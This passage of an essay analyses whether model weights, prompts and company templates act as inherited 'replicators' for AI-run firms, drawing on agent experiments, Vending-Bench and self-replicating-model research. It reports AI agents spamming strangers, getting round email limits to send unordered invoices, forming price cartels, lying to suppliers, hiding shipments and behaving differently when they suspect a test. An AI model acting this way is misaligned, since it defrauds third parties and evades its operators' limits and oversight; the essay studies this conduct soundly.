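*The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) shows how much work people do to keep a copy faithful. An American electronics company spent $30 million moving production of a complex server to a plant in Britain, using Intel's approach. D'Adderio visited almost daily for two years. Engineers watched the American staff, consulted their manuals and wrote the production steps into a computer model that both sites used. Every difference needed approval, and a joint committee held weekly calls and met in person each quarter. The British plant downgraded some of its procedures to match the American ones.

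The records still had gaps. A British manager complained that when someone asked where a procedure was written down, the answer could be "Bob knows it". Once tests showed that the two plants produced statistically comparable results, the company dissolved the committee and let engineers change the model. The British plant then began to diverge from the original.

### What software staff would change

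A human company can make close copies of a shop or factory if it pays for them and keeps checking them. The claim that corporations lack DNA therefore survives only as a claim about copying over generations. Intel's plants were all copied from its development line, and the foreign Mail Boxes Etc. networks from one American plan, and in both cases the parent company stayed involved. None of these studies follows an independent firm that produced a faithful copy which then produced another, as a lineage requires.

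Close copying under central control also leaves little variation for selection to act on. Yudkowsky considers self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted so that any error would scramble them. They would copy perfectly but hardly evolve, because their descendants would not differ in any useful way. Copy Exactly has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Intel's rule was to introduce each improvement at all the matched plants together, so no plant could outcompete the others by keeping a better recipe to itself. Sending the same new prompt to every lamp shop on the same day would have the same effect. Better copying helps a population of firms evolve only if some differences remain and the owners keep the profitable ones.

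Tacit knowledge is the obstacle to copying that AI-run firms are most likely to escape, because copying a model's weights copies its skill. An owner who doesn't know which lines of a prompt matter can copy them all. However, being hard to copy also protects a business. Bengtsson and Lindkvist describe a simulation by Jan Rivkin in which a simple strategy soon lost its advantage to imitators, while a very complex one was too hard for either imitators or the company itself to copy. At moderate complexity, the company copied its strategy better than imitators did, because it could consult the original. A lamp shop that depends mainly on a rented model has little protection, because a rival can rent the same model. Patel expects protection to come instead from private data and other intellectual property, such as the driving records that Tesla has and its competitors don't.

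Human branches lose skilled staff, and managers have to keep training replacements. Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* reports a study by Dimo Ringov and colleagues suggesting that chains that concentrate on opening outlets can neglect the routines in their existing ones. In an AI-run branch, the system prompt stays the same without anyone's attention, but replacing the model is like replacing every employee on the same day. The notes that agents write will also make two initially identical branches differ.

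A copied shop still has to adapt to its new location. If the owner opens a lamp shop in Austria, copying the files may take an afternoon, and a saved copy of the original makes it easy to undo a bad change. But the new shop also has to deal with Austrian customers, suppliers and consumer law. The Canadian licensee spent four years learning what to change. An agent could read every past order in minutes, but it would still have to wait for Austrians to buy lamps and return some.

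## Model weights: seven AI models given the same business task

If model weights are the replicator, otherwise identical firms that run on different models should behave differently, and each new firm should get its model from its parent firm. Most of the evidence so far is about behaviour.

### Seventy-two hours with $300

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment close to a substitution test on weights. Bottleneck Labs, which studies businesses run by AI agents, gave each of seven leading models a bank account with $300, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, web browsing tools, and a Stripe payment account. The same program called every model. Each agent had 72 hours and a single instruction, "Make as much money as you can, starting now".

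Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audits public code. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until it hit its email limit, then bought a subscription from another mail provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it too. Qwen then switched to sending invoices through Stripe, because Stripe emails them to the recipients itself. It billed strangers 50 times for work they hadn't ordered, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that anyone who had received a free audit was a fair target.

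Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, chose résumé rewriting as its business. It collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and emailed them repeatedly, and one job seeker complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When Grok hit its email limit, it also started sending Stripe invoices, though only for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs after learning of the spam and cancelled all the invoices.

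OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much tamer. It offered to repair a company's landing page within 48 hours, wrote to 20 prospects and got no replies. Almost every agent slept for most of its three days, and Meta's Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

The seven agents made 27,053 tool calls, sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself. Their combined account balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about another $2,800, or $400 per agent. The average agent would therefore have used up its $300 before the end if it had paid for its own model.

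The models behaved very differently, but their businesses all had the same revenue, so selection could not have favoured any of them for its income. Some of the strangers might have paid if the invoices had not been cancelled.

Qwen and Grok come from different companies, but they independently found the same way around the email limit in their shared set-up. Both billed strangers through Stripe, which emailed invoices without a cap. Removing Stripe would probably have stopped the billing in both cases, so this behavior came from the weights and the tools together.

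The combined starting balance of $2,100 is seven times $300, so each model ran once. That is a serious limit, because one early decision can shape all three days. Grok soon settled on résumés, which led it to a forum thread full of job seekers' addresses. On another run it might have picked something with no obvious list of people to pester. A rented model is also more than its weights, since the company that hosts it can add its own instructions, filters and settings.

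No agent opened a second business, and Bottleneck Labs didn't create one by copying the first. Under the substitution test, changing the weights probably changes behaviour, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the weights are a replicator or part of the surroundings.

### Separating the model from luck

A simulation can be run many times, which makes it easier to measure how much chance affects the results. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. The run ends if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

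*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the newest standings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model made.

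Two of the models in Bottleneck Labs' experiment have also run the vending machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 and Grok 4.5 averaged $3,887. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large over repeated runs. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, second and third on the September leaderboard, were only $245 apart, and their scores had margins of $2,094 and $1,181, so those two can't be ranked with confidence.

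The ten best models on that leaderboard allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from the choice of model. Their averages have a variance of about 5.5 million squared dollars. Some of this is luck, because an average of five runs is still partly luck, so we subtract that portion. How much to subtract depends on what the margins mean. They could describe how far single runs spread around the average, or how uncertain the average itself is, in which case single runs spread $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far. In millions of squared dollars, the model's share of the variance among single runs is

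$$\frac{5.2}{5.2+1.7}\approx 75\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{3.8}{3.8+8.5}\approx 31\%$$

On the second reading, most of the difference between two single runs would be luck, even with different models, so an experiment that runs each model once could mislead. The model's share of the variance also depends on which models are tested. GPT-6 Astra's lead accounts for about two-thirds of the variance between the averages, and adding weak models such as Grok 4.3, which averaged $35, would raise that share.

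Some differences in conduct also recur from run to run. In Andon Labs' arena version of the simulation, several models run machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true price when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

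Behavior that starts in a model's weights can end up in its notes. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. If an owner copied those notes into a shop running on a more honest model, the new shop might inherit the policy.

These scores can depend on a model's settings as well as its weights. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an earlier Andon Labs post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did far better with the same weights when the testers turned its reasoning effort down from "Max" to "High". But Claude Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting.

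The other complication is that models may notice the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's own paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. The model placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its poor score. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs has warned that models behave differently in simulation, and gave the example of Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Bottleneck Labs' experiment avoids this problem because its agents dealt with real strangers, but it has only one run per model. Together, the two designs are good evidence that swapping the model changes how a business behaves.

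### Family trees of weights

To be a replicator, the weights must also form lineages. They can do so when someone copies the file, which produces an identical model on another machine, or when someone fine-tunes the model (continues its training on new data), which produces a changed file with an identifiable parent.

Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, holds the largest public collection of such parent and child models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million of them into family trees, each starting from a base model. It compares the models' recorded traits, such as licence and language, and the text of their model cards, the pages on which publishers describe them. Models in the same family were more alike than unrelated ones. Godfrey-Smith thinks this resemblance is enough inheritance for evolution.

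But two children of one parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Ordinary copying with occasional random errors would give the opposite pattern, since a parent and child are one copying step apart and siblings are two. A small calculation shows what has to happen instead. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each child independently switches to the other value with probability $\mu$. A child matches its parent with probability $1-\mu$. Two siblings match if both kept the value or both switched:

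$$(1-\mu)^2+\mu^2$$

Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if changes are very common ($\mu$ above one half) and tend to go the same way. If one child in ten switches ($\mu = 0.1$), 90 percent of children match their parent and 82 percent of sibling pairs match. If eight in ten switch, the figures are 20 and 68 percent.

Laufer and colleagues found changes of that kind. Licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. Multilingual models had descendants listed for English only, and model cards became shorter and more often followed a template. People who adapt models want similar things from them, so they make the same changes.

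The study looks at traits that publishers write down, so it doesn't measure whether a child model behaves like its parent. A fine-tuned model may have a new licence and a two-line model card and still keep almost all of its parent's skill with customers. Nobody has yet checked, across a few hundred of these families, whether models fine-tuned from a pushy sales agent are also pushy.

Commercial developers also derive models from earlier ones. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) quotes Google's model card, which describes Gemini 4 Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". On paddo's own coding test, Carbon had 17 clean runs out of 20 and Argon had 16. Inheritance would produce similar scores, but two unrelated strong models might also score this closely.

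Conduct seems less stable than skill from one release to the next. Opus 5 joined cartels, but Opus 5.5 didn't. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A shared brand name is weak evidence of descent, since a developer may train a new model from scratch and give it the next number. Still, an owner who upgrades the lamp shop to the next version of the "same" model can't assume that the shop will behave as it did before.

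### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait without anyone copying its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. Afterwards the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

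The effect depended on ancestry. Cloud and colleagues saw it when teacher and student had the same base model, or starting points that matched closely, and not when the base models differed. They also proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate those outputs, with one small step of size $\eta$, shifts its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. We can measure how far this step points in the teacher's direction by multiplying the two shifts together:

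$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. It has appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in small open models from Alibaba and Google. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect results from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. If the argument is right, the effect may be rare in models that developers train in other ways.

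When a student model does pick up a teacher model's trait this way, it counts as copying, because the resemblance comes from the teacher. Suppose the owner of the lamp shop fine-tuned a new model on thousands of the old agent's order records. If both models came from the same base, the new one could pick up the old one's leniency about refunds even if the records contained no refunds. Reading the records would not reveal this, but a substitution test would.

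### Who makes the copies

The lamp shop's owner doesn't do any of this, because the AI company keeps the weights and runs as many copies as its customers need. The shop's success hardly affects that number. If 10,000 similar shops rent the model and this owner opens nine more, the AI company needs capacity for 10,009 shops, an increase of 0.09 percent.

The owner copies the model's name into each new shop, usually as a line in a settings file. That line can pass the substitution test. If the owner switches the first shop to another model, the shop's behaviour changes, and a third shop cloned from it will use the new model too. So a successful owner's choice of model can spread with the firm. But the owner can choose only from the available models, cannot improve any of them, and may lose the routine if the developer changes what runs under that name.

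Developers have their own reasons for deciding which weights continue. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it earned $9,235 on the vending machine, less than the $11,182 of Opus 5, so Anthropic was evidently not selecting mainly for vending profits. The price of running a model also affects profit. Andon Labs paid $810 to run GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year and $104 to run GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428. These fees reduce Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. According to paddo, Google set the price of both Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, which makes a shop that runs on either one less profitable even though the weights stay the same.

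A firm has its own line of weights only if it keeps the file. It can download an open model, fine-tune it on its own customers' data, and give the result to each new branch. As the firm grows, it then makes more copies of that file, which a competitor can't simply rent.

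## Language models that reproduce: weights or text as the inherited part

People made every copy in the family trees on Hugging Face, and companies decide which commercial models have successors. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built models, most of them tiny, that produce their own offspring, to test whether language models can evolve by natural selection. In one design, a parent passes on a text, and training on that text gives the child its weights. In another, the parent passes on its weights, and the text follows from them. The experiments don't involve firms, but they compare two candidates for the inherited part under conditions that no firm could provide.

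### A description used twice

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end. Copying the machine directly is no easier because, as Xie explains, a working machine reacts and changes while it is being examined.

In von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the constructor reads a description as instructions, and the copier duplicates the same description without interpreting it. Let $D$ be the constructor, copier and controller together, and let $I_D$ be a description of $D$ alone. The parent is $D$ with $I_D$ inside it, and so is the child. This avoids an infinite regress because $I_D$ doesn't describe itself, and the new $D$ is complete before a copy of $I_D$ is put into it.

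Von Neumann compared $I_D$ to a gene. A random error in it is usually lethal, since it tends to produce a $D$ that doesn't work. But the description can also cover another device, $F$, which the machine builds as a by-product. If an error changes the part that describes $F$, the machine still reproduces, but it and its descendants make $F'$ instead. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of such a machine as a general-purpose factory to this work.

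Von Neumann added that a natural gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues", whereas his machine needs a full description. A system prompt is more like the natural gene, because a few hundred words can steer a model without describing it.

A setup script for lamp shops could read a template to create the agents and also copy it, unread, into the new shop's folder. If the script skipped the copying, the second shop would work but would have no template for opening a third.

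### Text as the genome

In Hintze's system, the genome is a short text that is also a program. When it runs, it trains a new language model on the text itself until the model has more or less memorized it. Given a fixed opening phrase, the trained model writes the text out again, and this output is the next generation's genome. The model samples each character from the probabilities it has learned, so it makes occasional mistakes, which are the mutations. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the training and collects the output. It works the same way for every model and prevents a child from copying its parent's weights.

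The first genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 offspring texts from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If $u$ is the chance of a slip at each character, then

$$(1-u)^{1791}\approx\frac{43}{60},\qquad u\approx 0.00019$$

or about one slip in 5,400 characters. Every one of the slips was fatal. One of them garbled the name under which the program saves the child model, so the box couldn't find it.

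Fatal errors can't show whether errors are inherited, so Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which the program copies but doesn't execute. One surviving offspring had the word "ever" misspelled. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. The change was therefore inherited through two rounds of copying, as a lineage requires. However, it had no effect on what the models did, so by the substitution test it was inert.

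In a second experiment, Hintze started 100 models from a deliberately poor copier, and only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Settings such as the model's size and learning rate depended on 48 short lines, which a mutation could damage without breaking the program. Each model received the same computing budget and used what remained after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each joined two of the short lines and so disabled both, and one made the model slightly larger while the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both mutations. In this experiment the text meets the whole test for a replicator, since changes in it affected how well the models worked and were passed on to their descendants.

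In an earlier attempt, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources their training used. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. An investor could make the same mistake by backing lamp-shop chains that open branches quickly, if those branches couldn't work as shops.

### What selection keeps

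A genome can carry material that plays no role in copying, just as a firm's files can include old memos alongside the refund policy. Hintze added a different kind of extra content to each of three lines of models and followed each line for up to 300 steps. At each step, a few offspring competed and the best one replaced the parent.

| Extra content | Selected? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An abridged short story | No | Shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters, and its meaning drifted |
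| 100 facts, as questions and answers | No | 26 lines changed; the model then answered 84 questions correctly |
| A 64-letter table for a simple game | Yes | Score rose from 47.5 percent to perfect in 107 steps |

In the game, a simulated agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The table improved quickly because Hintze had built a mechanism into the genome that varied only those 64 letters. Each child differed from its parent in about four of them, and on average 16 of 20 offspring matched the parent everywhere else in the genome.

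Selection in this line depended only on the game score, so parts of the copying program decayed too. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Near the end, the device that varied the table damaged itself and could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used. In the story's line, where selection did favor efficient copying, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

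### Weights as the genome

Hintze then reversed the arrangement, so that the child inherited its parent's weights. The parent model generated a text, again a program, that loaded the weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the child. The same text contained a table for the block-catching game, which determined how many offspring the model was likely to have. An error in the text could spoil one child, but only changes to the weights could be inherited by later generations.

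The ancestor had 10,761 weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, each weight had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so about one weight changed per child and a third of the children were exact copies. At the lowest rate, about one child in 30 differed from its parent. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each rate for up to 5,000 generations.

The ancestor handled 50 percent of the falling blocks correctly. Working models in later generations averaged only 57 to 60 percent, and no population came near a perfect score. The share of models that worked fell, and it fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. About 70 percent of the text was program code, so most mutations that had any effect damaged the ability to reproduce.

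Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because their weights had come to produce a text in which two stray characters disabled the instruction that changes the weights. From then on, every child was an exact copy of its parent. All twelve arrived at the same two characters independently.

These results don't show that text is a better genome than weights in general. In the line that mastered the game, only the game table varied, whereas changes in the weight-based models were spread across the whole model. Hintze also tried only a narrow range of settings. Random damage to weights is also a poor approximation of how developers derive one commercial model from another, because they train it further, which changes the weights in a direction that improves performance on the training data.

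### Teaching a child

Full-size models contain far more knowledge than fits in one text, so a text alone can't pass on their abilities, and a child model would have to learn from its parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest pretrained models, with 0.6 billion weights. The parent generated a large collection of text on no particular topic. Hintze then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment), and periodically trained it to write out the genome as well.

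The two kinds of inheritance behaved very differently. After about a billion tokens, most of the child's offspring texts worked and many were exact copies. After two billion, the child had still recovered only about a third of its parent's skill on seven standard tests. Hintze measured this as

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{child's score}-\text{chance}}{\text{parent's score}-\text{chance}}$$

On a test where guessing gives 25 percent, a parent scoring 61 and a child scoring 37 would give a recovery of one third. The child did best on material like the parent's own unprompted writing, and it kept more of the facts that the parent was surest of. It isn't clear how much the child would gain from further training. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line fits the data as well.

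Making this child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only the first. If firms passed on their staff's skill at this rate, $h$ would be $1/3$ in the earlier model, where $h$ is the fraction of its parents' lead that a firm keeps. The population in that model could then never get more than half of $S$ ahead.

### The trade-off between fidelity and variation

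Copying the file of weights avoids this loss because the child inherits everything its parent learned. But, as with Yudkowsky's encrypted machines, exact copying creates no new variation for selection to act on. Selection can still sort existing differences. If ten lamp shops start with different refund limits and their owners clone only the profitable shops, the best of the ten limits will spread, but no new limit will appear.

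Selection pushes populations toward this dead end. Suppose a version of Hintze's first model appeared that copied itself without errors, and that each version had 20 offspring. All 20 of the new version's offspring would work, against about 14 of the old one's, so the ratio of new to old would grow by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Starting as one model in a hundred, the new version would be the majority after 14 generations, even if the old version's errors would eventually have led to something better. In living things, chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the error rate above zero. A language model can reach zero, as the twelve frozen populations did. Hintze tried to prevent this by barring exact copies from reproducing, and all 80 populations tested under that rule died out.

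The way out is to vary some parts and protect the rest. Take the text of the weight-based ancestor, with 1,430 characters of code and 600 of other material, mostly the game table. As a simplification, let errors strike every character at the same rate $u$. The chance that a child has a change in the other material and none in the code is about

$$\left(1-e^{-600u}\right)e^{-1430u}$$

When errors can fall anywhere in the text, at most 13 percent of children are useful experiments, with a new table and everything else intact. This maximum occurs at about one error per 1,700 characters, because a lower rate gives too few changes and a higher one breaks too much code. In the line that varied only its table, nearly every child had a new table and about 80 percent were intact elsewhere, so almost 80 percent were useful experiments.

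### Files that people copy and edit

An AI-run organization can go further than that device. A computer copies the shop's prompt without error, and then a person or an agent changes only the refund limit. Because copying and varying are separate operations, better copying need not mean less variation.

The best large-scale evidence of such editing comes from software projects, where developers write instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 67 percent of the instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than once. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by adding a prohibition. This is much closer to how Nelson and Winter's firms look for new routines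 when they are in trouble than to random mutation.

An exactly copied text can become outdated as the world changes around it, a problem that Hintze's drifting story didn't have. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders were, taken from the instruction files of 3,346 projects. They estimate that only 2.2 percent were wrong. When developers moved code and made a statement out of date, they corrected it 61 percent of the time, mostly in the same set of changes. Rules matched the code less often. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the existing code already broke 33 when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The broken rules are nominal routines in Winter's sense, and an exact copy of the file passes them on along with the rules that people follow.

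Copying is exact only if a program copies the file. An agent that rewrites the text introduces errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits in which the second reversed the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three strongest models, all from early 2026, had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, or about 1.4 percent per edit. At that rate, a prompt that an agent rewrote for each new shop would lose about 13 percent of its content by the tenth shop, though newer models may do better.

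Most of the models in that study edited Python code without loss but lost more when editing prose. Errors in code are also easier to catch because the code often stops working, like Hintze's broken genomes. A shop whose prompt has the wrong refund limit can keep operating, and the owner may copy the mistake into the next shop's prompt.

Xie's Dalek is closer to an organization than Hintze's models are, because its agents call a full-size model over the internet, and an owner can replace that model without changing the rest. In one run, the agent wrote a tool for handling files and used it to save a note. Its offspring inherited the tool but not the note. In an earlier run, with a different passage in its instructions, the agent wrote only a throwaway tool that contained the answer to that one task. These were single runs, so they show that such inheritance can work, but not how often it does.

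Several features of Hintze's experiments don't carry over to an AI-run organization. The models that evolved had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights and did almost nothing besides copy themselves. The smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion weights, about 45 times as many as the one that Hintze taught a child. The box also supplied the computing and kept its rules fixed, whereas an AI company can change its model or its prices while a lamp shop is open.

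Hintze leaves one further design untested, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts that is also inherited, with variation. A lamp-shop chain that owned its model could do this by training each new branch's copy on the chain's order records. The branch would start with all of its parent's skill but could still differ from it. Hintze calls this design Lamarckian, as Nelson and Winter called their theory of firms, and knows of no experiment in which such a collection of texts was inherited, varied and selected.

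## System prompts: importing a ready-made company of AI agents

An owner who rents a model can't alter its weights, but can copy and edit all the text that tells it what to do. Paperclip, open-source software for running a company of AI agents, lets an owner copy that text for a whole company at once. It came out on March 2, 2026, according to the documentation for Bernstein (2026), a rival tool. A chief executive agent reports to the user, who acts as the board of directors, and other agents report to the chief executive, each with a job description and a monthly budget. Each agent starts on a schedule or when somebody assigns it a task, works for a while and stops. Paperclip calls this a heartbeat.

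Paperclip's makers advertised ready-made companies with the words "Download a business. Import. Run." By August 2026, Paperclip had about 79,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than the number of companies in operation.

### What an exported company contains

Paperclip's *Export & Import* describes an exported company as a folder of text files. One file holds the company's name, description and goal. Each agent has a file with its role, its manager and the instructions that serve as its system prompt. The folder can also hold projects and skills. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as reviewing code, and sometimes includes scripts and examples. An agent loads a skill only when needed. A settings file lists the agents' budgets, the names of the keys and passwords they need, and the type of program that runs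 each agent, which Paperclip calls an adapter.

The instructions can be detailed. According to Paperclip's *Agents*, every new chief executive agent starts with four files: an operating manual, a persona, a checklist and notes on tools. The agent is supposed to go through the checklist every time it wakes. Its eight steps include reading the day's plan, fetching assignments, delegating work and saving facts to memory. Few human firms have written down a routine so completely. In Winter's terms, the checklist is still only the nominal routine, since the agent may skip a step.

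Paperclip never exports the keys and passwords themselves. According to Paperclip's *Back up and restore a company*, exports also leave out run history, the log of what the agents did. Agents can also keep long-term notes, which SkillsCat's *PARA Memory Files* describes as files in each agent's home folder. The listed contents of a package don't include that folder, or customers, contracts or money. A budget in the package is a spending limit, and the new owner has to find the funds.

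The package contains no model either, though it can specify one. In an example from the *Agent Companies Specification*, a draft standard for the format, the settings file specifies a version of Claude Opus. Whoever imports the package can choose a different model. Paperclip's *Company Administration* describes a menu of adapters for each incoming agent. By default, agents that join an existing company get the same adapter as its chief executive.

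### From one company to a second

Paperclip's template library lists 16 companies, including a game studio with 48 agents and a security auditor with 28. One of the smaller ones, GStack, is a software firm with 27 skills and five agents: a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a staff engineer, a release engineer and a quality tester. An owner could make a second company out of it.

1. The owner imports GStack from GitHub, and Paperclip creates company A.
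2. After a bad weekend, the owner adds a sentence to the release engineer's instructions that forbids releases on Fridays.
3. The owner exports company A. By default, the export command in Paperclip's *Company Commands* covers only the company file and the agents, so the owner asks for the skills as well. If a skill came from somewhere else, the package normally holds a reference to the original rather than its text.
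4. The owner imports the package as a new company, B. Paperclip first shows what it is going to create.
5. Company B has the same five agents, the same reporting lines and the Friday rule, but all the agents' schedules are off. The owner enters the keys, reviews the budgets and turns the schedules on.

Company A's chief executive agent could do the third step itself, every night if the owner wanted, but not the fourth, because only a person with administrator rights can create a new company from a package. A Paperclip company therefore can't reproduce without human help. Its text can still be the part that is inherited, as in the lamp shop whose hosting service clones folders.

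The copying should be very accurate. The specification recommends recording a digital fingerprint of any file that a package takes from elsewhere. On import, the software compares the file with its fingerprint and stops if they don't match. Paperclip's *Your first company* describes each company as self-contained, so a later change to A's instructions does not reach B. The two can therefore diverge, and one can do better than the other. Intel's rule of changing every plant together was meant to prevent such divergence.

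### The substitution test on a package

The documentation is enough to tell whether a change appears in the copy, which is half of the substitution test. The other half needs an experiment, such as giving company A the same 50 release requests before and after the Friday rule. The table assumes that the owner exports the company as described above.

| What the owner changes in company A | Does company B get it? | Likely outcome |
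|---|---|---|
| The release engineer's instructions | Yes | Replicator |
| A skill that the owner wrote | Only if the owner exports skills | Replicator or part of the surroundings |
| The agents' spending limits | Yes, unless the owner resets them | Replicator, if agents ever reach the limits |
| The company's brand colour | Yes | Inert passenger |
| The agents' notes | No | Part of the surroundings |
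| The choice of model | Only if the importer keeps it | Replicator or part of the surroundings |

One option in the export command can determine which class a skill falls into. An owner who forgets that option gets a company with the right job titles but none of the specialist know-how.

Two Paperclip companies can also resemble each other when neither descends from the other. Their chief executives start with the same four files, so if both owners leave those files unchanged, the companies will plan and delegate in much the same way. Their shared ancestor is Paperclip's default text. A Friday rule with the same odd wording in both companies, like the lamp shops' shared $40 cutoff, would be better evidence of copying.

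### How much written instructions change results

A Paperclip owner would want an experiment that runs the same company under different instructions. Such experiments are hard to find, but there is good evidence about skills. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks, each with an automatic pass-or-fail check, in eight fields including finance, cybersecurity and office work. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had prepared. Each skill covered a type of problem, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a particular answer.

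The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), which fits the researchers' explanation that skills help most with procedures that were rare in the models' training data.

These results allow a comparison between skills and models, using the same method as for the four invented firms. Treat each combination with and without skills as a separate firm, which makes 36 firms. The variance of their pass rates, in squared percentage points, is about

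$$\underbrace{99}_{\text{model and harness}}+\underbrace{69}_{\text{skills}}+\underbrace{9}_{\text{how they combine}}=177$$

The choice of model and harness explains about 56 percent of the difference, skills explain 39 percent, and the remaining 5 percent depends on which combination gets the skills. The text's share is large even though the models range from GPT-5.5 down to small, cheap ones, and it would be larger among firms that all rented similar models. Text can also make up for a weaker model. In the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash with skills passed 44.7 percent of the time, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 without them (42.1 percent).

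The real effect of a template is probably smaller than this. Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. They also supplied the right skills for each task, while a Paperclip agent may have to pick from a long list, and in their results bundles of more than three modules did worse than smaller ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), whose design appeared in November, is meant to test this situation by letting agents choose from an installed library, with and without memory. SkillsBench tested skills alone, so it gives no evidence on whether job titles, personas and reporting lines, which fill a good part of a company template, help at all.

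### Moving a prompt to another model

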